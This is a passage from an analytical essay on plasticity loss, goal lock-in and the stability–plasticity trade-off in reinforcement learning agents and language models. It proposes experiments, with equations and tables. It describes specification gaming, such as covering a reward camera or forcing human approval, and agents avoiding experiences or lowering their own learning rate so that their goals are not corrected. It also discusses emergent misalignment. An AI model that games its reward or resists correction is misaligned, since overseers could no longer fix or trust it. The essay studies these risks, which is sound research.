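The most serious objection to equating plasticity loss with lock-in of goals is that a change of goal may be much easier to learn than the random targets researchers often use to measure plasticity, as in the probe tasks of *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*.

Klein and colleagues describe how an agent's value function can be treated as a linear output layer on top of learned features. Suppose damage has left a network with only 20 independent features across 1,000 states. By adjusting only its output weights, it can capture on average 20/1,000, or 2%, of the variation in random targets, so it would do terribly on a probe task. But if one of those 20 features indicates the red lamp and another the green lamp, the network can learn the corrected values by changing two weights.

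The cheese agent provides some evidence that the necessary features can already exist. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one of its middle layers tracked the cheese, even though the agent often ignored it. Changing just one of that layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. This control was partial, and locations far from the path to the top right corner were harder to target. The researchers edited the activations by hand, so the result doesn't show that retraining would find an equally small change. The agent had also trained to reach cheese, so we should expect it to have features for cheese. An agent that had learned only to go west might have no features for the green lamp.

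*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. If the same is true when rewards change, a series of small corrections might be easier to learn than a sudden reversal.

One reply is that the output layer can itself be part of the damage. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, studied this in language models, where an output matrix W turns internal features into a score for every token. During training, the error signal g has to pass back through W to reach the layers below. They measured how much of the signal gets through for a task D:

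$$R_D = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{\lVert W^{T} g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\right]$$

If R falls from 4 to 1, the layers below receive a signal half as strong for the same error. Ren and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text. R gradually fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, but did not decline comparably for biomedical text. Later copies of the model also learned the three other tasks more slowly. Restoring the original output layer recovered part of the lost ability, and the models whose R had fallen most tended to benefit most (rank correlation 0.83).

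This is good evidence that a worn output layer can slow learning, but it only partly answers the objection. The signal that updates W doesn't have to pass through W. In Ren and colleagues' equations, the output layer's direct contribution to learning depends on the features and the errors. Low transmission through W therefore mainly hinders corrections that require new features, and a correction that only requires changing the output layer could still succeed.

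The objection fails when the existing features can't express the correction, as in the earlier example where the two rooms had parallel features. It also fails when an agent's policy has become so confident that it gets almost no gradient anywhere. Whether an agent that has lost plasticity can learn a new goal thus depends on what its features still distinguish, which a general plasticity score doesn't measure.

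### An experiment that would decide the question

Comparing a trained agent with a fresh one is not enough to show whether plasticity loss amounts to lock-in of goals, because the trained agent has an old goal and may also have lost plasticity. *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks* (2024) came close to the right design by swapping the rewards of a red cell and a green cell and retraining agents that had learned the original task. Random exploration during retraining made their value estimates more accurate, and the results depended on how the original network was trained. A decisive experiment would also have to vary plasticity while keeping the old goal the same.

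Plasticity injection makes this possible because it adds fresh weights without changing the agent's initial behavior. The experiment would need four groups:

| Group | Old goal | Treatment before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Worn | Yes | None |
| Restored | Yes | Plasticity injection |
| Fresh | No | None |
| Fresh with injection | No | Plasticity injection |

The last group would show whether injection affects learning even when there is no lost plasticity to restore.

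The researchers would first train agents to seek a red diamond through many rounds of new mazes. In Juliani and Ash's experiments, this kind of training made PPO agents learn worse without changing their goal. Before going further, they would have to confirm that the agents still sought the diamond, and use probe tasks to confirm that the agents had lost plasticity and that injection restored it. Ma and colleagues traced most plasticity loss to the critic, but the actor chooses the actions, so an actor-critic agent should receive injection in both networks.

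Agents would then earn the corrected reward by reaching a red cross. Every maze would contain both the cross and the diamond, and reaching the diamond would end the episode without a reward. Without this penalty, training could leave the old goal intact in every previously trained group, whatever its plasticity.

All four groups would first learn from the same recorded experience under the corrected reward, so that differences in exploration couldn't explain the results. The agents would therefore need to be able to learn from stored data. They would then act for themselves, starting with equally random behavior, because Grieco and colleagues found that the spread of an agent's actions can affect both exploration and learning.

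The researchers would measure the reward each agent earns after the correction, its choices between the diamond and the cross in familiar and unfamiliar mazes, and the number of updates needed to remove the old goal. The fresh agents would set the standard for removal, because even they might sometimes choose the diamond for its color. In Brown and Young's model, with features that don't affect one another, a fresh agent would choose the diamond about 6% of the time after this training and a fully corrected agent about 8%, so 10% would be a reasonable threshold.

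If N is the number of updates needed to reach that threshold, the effect of plasticity loss is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{N_{\text{worn}}}{N_{\text{restored}}}$$

A slowdown of 1 would mean that plasticity loss did not slow the removal of the goal. If the restored agents needed 10,000 updates and the worn ones 500,000, the slowdown would be 50. To distinguish slow correction from lock-in, the researchers would need to keep training the worn agents long after the restored ones had changed and check whether their preference was still falling.

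| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Restored agents give up the diamond, but worn agents stop improving and keep seeking it | Plasticity loss causes lock-in in this setting |
| Worn agents also give it up, but need many more updates | Plasticity loss delays correction without causing lock-in |
| Both give it up equally fast, although worn agents do worse on probe tasks | The correction is easier than the probes, as the output-layer objection predicts |
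| Both earn the new reward but still choose the diamond in unfamiliar mazes | The old goal persists for another reason, such as gaps in what retraining covers |
| Worn agents no longer seek either object | The network can't learn the correction, but the old goal is gone too |
| Restored agents learn the new reward more slowly than fresh ones | Old knowledge interferes, or injection restored only part of the lost plasticity |

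Repeating the experiment with injection at different times would show whether the goal forms before the network loses plasticity, which is a premise of the argument. Nikishin and colleagues used this approach to estimate when Atari agents lose plasticity. The loss seemed to occur by about 25 million frames in Phoenix, but not until about 100 million in Space Invaders.

Injection has one drawback for this purpose, which is that the frozen old network could bring back the diamond preference in unfamiliar mazes. Nakatsuka and Kubo's method of swapping activation slopes avoids this and can also make a healthy network learn worse. After the swap, a unit's output is

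$$h = \varphi(z_0) + \varphi(z + o) - \varphi(z_0 + o)$$

where z₀ is the unit's preactivation at the time of the swap, z is its current preactivation, and o is the difference between another network's preactivation and z₀. Suppose a ReLU unit has a preactivation of −1, so it outputs zero and passes no gradient, while the matching unit in a healthy network has a preactivation of 2. Then o is 3, and the output is 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, as before. But the unit now passes gradients as the healthy one would. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's image classifiers, adjusting the learning rate to match the larger gradients or weight changes did not reproduce the benefit.

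Nobody has tried this swap on a reinforcement learning agent with an unwanted goal. The most informative version would take a diamond-seeking agent that still learns well and replace its slopes with those of an agent that has lost plasticity. Its initial choices would stay exactly the same, so if the diamond preference then became much harder to remove, the loss of plasticity would have to be the reason.

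## Stability against plasticity as a design choice for alignment

Even if such an experiment established how plasticity loss affects an agent's goals, developers would still have to decide how changeable those goals should be. An agent that learns readily from every new reward is easy to correct but also easy to corrupt. Researchers have studied a version of this choice since the 1970s, though mostly for memories and skills.

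### The stability–plasticity dilemma

In 1976, Stephen Grossberg described an instability in networks that learn to sort inputs into categories without a teacher. New inputs could keep overwriting the categories they had already learned. He later gave the name "stability–plasticity dilemma" to the general problem of how a brain can learn quickly without forgetting just as quickly. *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) gives the example of people who learn a new friend's face without forgetting their family's faces.

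Grossberg's answer was a network with two cooperating parts, which Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) describe in detail in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*. The first part stores a prototype for each category and compares new inputs with it. Alone, it would be either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it kept rewriting old ones. The second part detects poor matches and starts a search for a better category or a new one.

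A threshold called vigilance determines what counts as a poor match. Two patterns that share two of their three features match by 67%, while two that share 30 of 31 features match by 97%. With vigilance at 80%, the network would put the first two patterns in separate categories and the other two in the same one. When a mistake leads to punishment, vigilance rises and the network learns finer distinctions.

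Grossberg recommends stability for only some kinds of learning. In motor learning, it is useful for new learning to erase the old, because adults should not control their arms with the motor settings they learned as infants.

Catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases what a network learned before, later became a central problem for neural networks. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) places it at one end of a continuum and entrenchment, in which early learning interferes with later learning, at the other. People recognize words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned later, and some simulated networks show a similar advantage for items learned early.

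Mermillod and colleagues trace entrenchment partly to the sigmoid activation function, whose output y lies between 0 and 1. With a squared error, the signal that corrects a unit with target t is

$$(y - t)\,y\,(1 - y)$$

A unit's learning signal is its error multiplied by the slope y(1 − y). If the target is 0, a unit that outputs 0.5 gets a signal of 0.125. A unit that outputs 0.99 has a larger error, but its signal is only about 0.01. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope raises the second signal to about 0.11. In Mermillod and colleagues' simulations, this change removed the advantage of early items, although an earlier study had found that the advantage survived a similar change. Without the constant, entrenched networks showed much less catastrophic forgetting, because the flat slope that made early learning hard to change also protected it.

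Research on continual learning first concentrated on forgetting, and Pan and colleagues note that plasticity loss has since become a major concern too. *FIRE* (2026) lists three main ways to prevent forgetting: constraining changes to the weights, replaying old data, and giving each task separate parameters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can look stable simply because it has stopped learning. Replaying all past experience or adding a model for every task avoids this, but requires ever more storage or computation.

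### When the starting policy is worth keeping

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that the right balance depends on how good the agent is to begin with. They studied agents that first train on a fixed dataset and then continue learning by acting in the environment. Such an agent has two sources of earlier knowledge, which are its pretrained policy and the dataset. The starting level is the average return of whichever is better. The best return the agent later reaches then splits into three parts:

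$$J_{\text{best}} = J_{\text{start}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{worst}} - J_{\text{start}})}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{worst}})}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

If an agent's reward starts at 70, drops to 40, and then climbs to 90, its stability is −30 and its plasticity is 50. Plasticity in this sense measures gains in reward, not how well a network learns compared with a fresh one. An agent that fell from 70 to 0 and climbed back to 70 would have a plasticity of 70 without having improved on its starting level.

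One study tested the prediction that training should preserve whichever source of knowledge is better. It used 63 settings covering walking robots, mazes, and object manipulation, with ten runs in each.

| Starting point | What training should preserve | Settings that matched the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy better than dataset | Policy | 24 of 32 |
| About equal | Either one | 2 of 8 |
| Policy worse than dataset | Dataset | 19 of 23 |

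Only three of the 18 mismatches went in the opposite direction from the prediction. In the "about equal" group, most differences were small.

Too much stability also hurt performance. Li and colleagues compared two ways to preserve a policy that was better than the dataset: letting the agent collect 5,000 steps of new experience before its first update, or penalizing actions outside the data throughout training. The first method, which is less restrictive, did better in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty did better only when the policy was already close to optimal. One would expect resets to help most when the policy was worse than the dataset, but even then, resetting the network while replaying the dataset beat replay alone in only 13 of 23 settings.

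The rule is practical because developers can measure both starting points by their average return. But return alone would not show which goal developers were preserving, since different goals can earn the same reward in training. The reward also stayed the same in all 63 settings, so the study doesn't show how to balance stability and plasticity when the reward was wrong.

### Protecting goals without knowing whether they are good

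A method that protects old learning protects a bad goal as well as a good one. Suppose a single weight determines how much an agent values diamonds. New training pulls it toward θ_new with strength a, while a penalty pulls it toward its old value θ_old with strength b. With quadratic losses, the weight settles at

$$\theta = \frac{a\,\theta_{\text{new}} + b\,\theta_{\text{old}}}{a + b}$$

If a weight's old value is 1, the new training favors 0, and the penalty for changing the weight is four times as strong as the new training, the weight ends at 0.8. Staying close to the old value is good if the new reward is faulty and bad if the new reward is meant to correct the old behavior, but the formula treats both cases the same.

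In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to make a simulated one-legged robot hop, first with the correct reward and then with a biased one. The agents' true returns fell while their policies kept updating, with no sign of numerical failure. A more rigid agent might have kept more of its earlier skill.

The same work tested two ways to correct an established error. In a simulated search for good experiments, all 19 selected runs had learned to rank a worse region above a better one. New observations that targeted this error corrected it more effectively than the same number of general observations. Putting a maze agent's old goal into the retraining mazes is a similar targeted correction. But Zhang and colleagues knew the correct answer and had chosen in advance which error to test, and they don't offer a way to discover unknown errors.

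In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but stopping at step 8 preserved their alignment and their performance on the task. In some other cases, keeping a model aligned meant stopping when it had made only 75% to 87% of the progress on the task.

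Correction can also appear easy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a few correct examples were enough to suppress the misbehavior, even when they came from a different subject. Other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove, according to the paper. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that rapid realignment largely disappeared when they controlled for response length. Some apparent corrections may therefore depend on superficial features of the training data.

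### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Steven Byrnes applies the dilemma to goals in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The essay concerns a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) with two learning algorithms, somewhat like a brain's. One updates its model of the world, as when it learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other uses rewards to update its desires, through TD learning or something similar, as when it discovers that a new activity is pleasant.

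Byrnes argues that the second algorithm makes the agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely. Any reward function developers can write will have flaws, so an agent that keeps updating its desires will eventually want whatever exploits those flaws. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the agent could force people to approve. Updating desires this far is over-sculpting, and the resulting behavior is called specification gaming.

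Suppose the developers reward the agent for reaching the green lamp in the maze, using a camera in the doorway that detects green light. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking from the doorway to the lamp has a value of 0.9. Covering the camera with green film takes one step fewer and has a value of 1. Once the agent has tried the film, it will learn to prefer it through TD learning.

Developers could prevent this by stopping updates to the agent's desires before it discovers the film. But if they stop before it has learned to seek the green lamp, it will keep going west, which is an example of under-sculpting. In Byrnes's terms, goal misgeneralization happens when desires fail to update, and specification gaming happens when updates make them worse.

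Ordinary plasticity loss would be a poor way to stop updates to an agent's desires, because it could also damage the agent's ability to learn about the world, and developers don't control when it happens. Byrnes wants the world model to keep learning and considers limiting only the updates to desires.

Stopping training at the right time would be enough if the agent learned the intended goal first and the exploit later. Byrnes doubts that it would, because the intended goal need not be simpler. Since people react only when they notice being misled, an agent may learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people", and stopping early would then preserve the wrong goal.

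Under-sculpting has two further problems. The smaller one is that the final goal depends on details of the agent's history, perhaps even on the random seed. The larger one is that the meaning of a frozen desire may change. Suppose a frozen output weight gives value to a feature that at first responds only to green lamps. If the feature comes to respond to green doors too as the agent learns, the agent will start seeking green doors, even though the weight is the same. Byrnes expects similar trouble with vague concepts such as "human flourishing", because the associations that make up a concept shift as an agent learns.

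A commenter on the essay is less worried, arguing that current language models already reason in detail about unusual moral situations and that much of human morality comes from culture rather than innate instinct. In reply to a similar objection, Byrnes says these situations aren't new to the models, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The disagreement is about whether moral concepts learned from text will still work in situations unlike anything in the text. Byrnes doesn't offer experiments that would settle it, and concludes that developers face a choice between two dangers.

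### When an agent avoids changing its own goals

An agent might also limit its own updates by avoiding experiences that it predicts would change what it wants. Byrnes, who has always avoided cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted, calls this kind of choice "deliberate incomplete exploration". An agent with access to its own code could limit its updates more directly, for instance by lowering its learning rate.

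The maze agent that always steps west isn't deliberately avoiding the east, because it cannot predict what would happen if it went there. Deliberate avoidance requires an agent that plans ahead and understands how it learns. Such an agent might stay away from the green lamp because it foresees that the reward there would make it stop seeking red lamps. Restoring its plasticity would not help, since its network could already learn. Training it on recorded trips to the green lamp might help, because the agent would not control which experiences it learned from.

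Byrnes considers such behavior a strong default for agents that care about the distant future. Someone leading a long disarmament project, for example, would refuse a drug that removed all desire to finish it. The default has exceptions because an agent's other desires can lead it to accept change. People often welcome changes in their values as they age, though they resist what they see as indoctrination.

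Whether self-protection is good depends on the agent's goal. An agent with the intended goal could keep a faulty reward from corrupting that goal, but an agent with a bad goal could use the same methods to avoid correction. This argument is about future agents, and the maze and Atari experiments don't test it because their agents had no model of their own training.

### Why persistent goals make early checks more reliable

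Stability also keeps a developer's tests valid for longer. Training is path dependent if small differences in its course can lead to large differences in the final model's behavior, and early properties often survive to the end of such training. If they survive, developers can check a model partway through training, when it is simpler and less capable of deception, and expect the result to hold for the finished model. Early corrections would also be more likely to last.

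Suppose that at the midpoint of training, half of all runs have produced an agent that seeks red, and the developers discard those runs. If each remaining agent has a 95% chance of keeping its goal, only 5% of them will end up seeking red. If the chance is 60%, 40% of them will. If it is 50%, half of them will, and the midpoint check is useless.

Path dependence also has drawbacks. Two laboratories could follow almost the same procedure and produce agents with different goals, so one laboratory's test results might not apply to the other's agent. And if developers find a bad goal in an early check, its persistence could make it hard to remove.

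The evidence on how well early checks would work is mixed. Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training, which suggests that an early test would have been informative. An early test of Tice and colleagues' language models could have been misleading, because later training reversed which of two models was more misaligned. The reliability of early checks probably depends on the training process, so developers would have to measure it by comparing early and late tests on the same models.

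### Reserving capacity for correction

Some proposals try to keep an agent's behavior stable while leaving it open to correction. Wang and colleagues worry that agents can lose the ability to learn from correction, so they propose a "plasticity reserve", a part of the network that ordinary training cannot change. One example is an adapter (a small set of added weights) that developers train only on corrections.

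The reserve can be small. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. The agent may still perform worse than if it used this capacity for its main task. Wang and colleagues accept some loss of performance and compare it to the distance a driver leaves for braking.

Even if the reserve's weights are protected, the rest of the network can learn to cancel the correction. Suppose the reserve lowers the value of the red lamp by 1, but the reward in ordinary training still favors red. The rest of the network can then learn to raise the value by 1. Developers would therefore need to fix the ordinary reward as well.

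Wang and colleagues did not test a reserve. Plasticity injection is the closest method researchers have tried, but it adds fresh weights only when an agent needs them, and researchers tested it on Atari games without changing the agent's goal.

Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for agents that modify themselves. An agent may keep a change only if its performance doesn't fall and its response to correction stays above a set minimum. This would rule out some useful improvements. The rule also works only if the agent can't rewrite it, so the check would have to run outside the parts of the system that the agent can edit.

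### Testing the response to a small correction

To enforce such a minimum, developers need a way to measure correctability. In a corrective-batch test, they copy the model, train the copy on a small, fixed set of corrections, and measure how much its behavior changes. They should also test the copy on related situations that were not in the batch, because a model may change only its answers to the examples it has just seen. A large change alone doesn't show that the model is correctable, since the copy may simply have become worse at everything.

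The tests require extra computation, and small declines would be hard to detect. In Wang and colleagues' toy study, the gain from a correction declined by far less than it varied within each group of learners. If the reported spreads are standard deviations and the runs are independent, it would take about 290 runs of each learner for the decline to reach two standard errors. Detecting a large loss of correctability would take far fewer runs.

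Researchers have already used similar tests for capabilities. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained temporary copies of their language models on Vietnamese to see how well they could still learn. A test for goals would use the same procedure but measure what the copy chooses, including in situations where the old and new goals conflict. The developers would supply the experience, so the copy could not avoid it by deliberately exploring too little.

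### Updating only in some situations

Selective updating would allow an agent's desires to change only under certain conditions. Byrnes suggests that human compassion works this way. On this account, the brain learns to recognize other people when they are physically present, and that learning pauses when they are absent. But the brain still uses what it has learned, so people can feel compassion for someone far away without gradually learning that it is safe to ignore them.

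A more direct version is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AGI, make the AGI strongly desire it, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes proposed a plan like this in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it, mainly because the concept's meaning could shift. No one has tested either version in the kind of AGI Byrnes describes, because it doesn't exist yet.

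Selective updating can let a mistake survive even when the agent encounters evidence against it. In Byrnes's example, if the thought of a spider is enough to trigger a person's fear of spiders, the fear can confirm itself, and thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not remove it. Carefully designed exposure therapy may be necessary. Similarly, developers could let a maze agent's preference between lamps change only when a trusted person supplies the reward. This would protect the agent from a faulty camera, but if it had already learned to prefer the red lamp, it would keep that preference through any number of unrewarded trips there until the person intervened.
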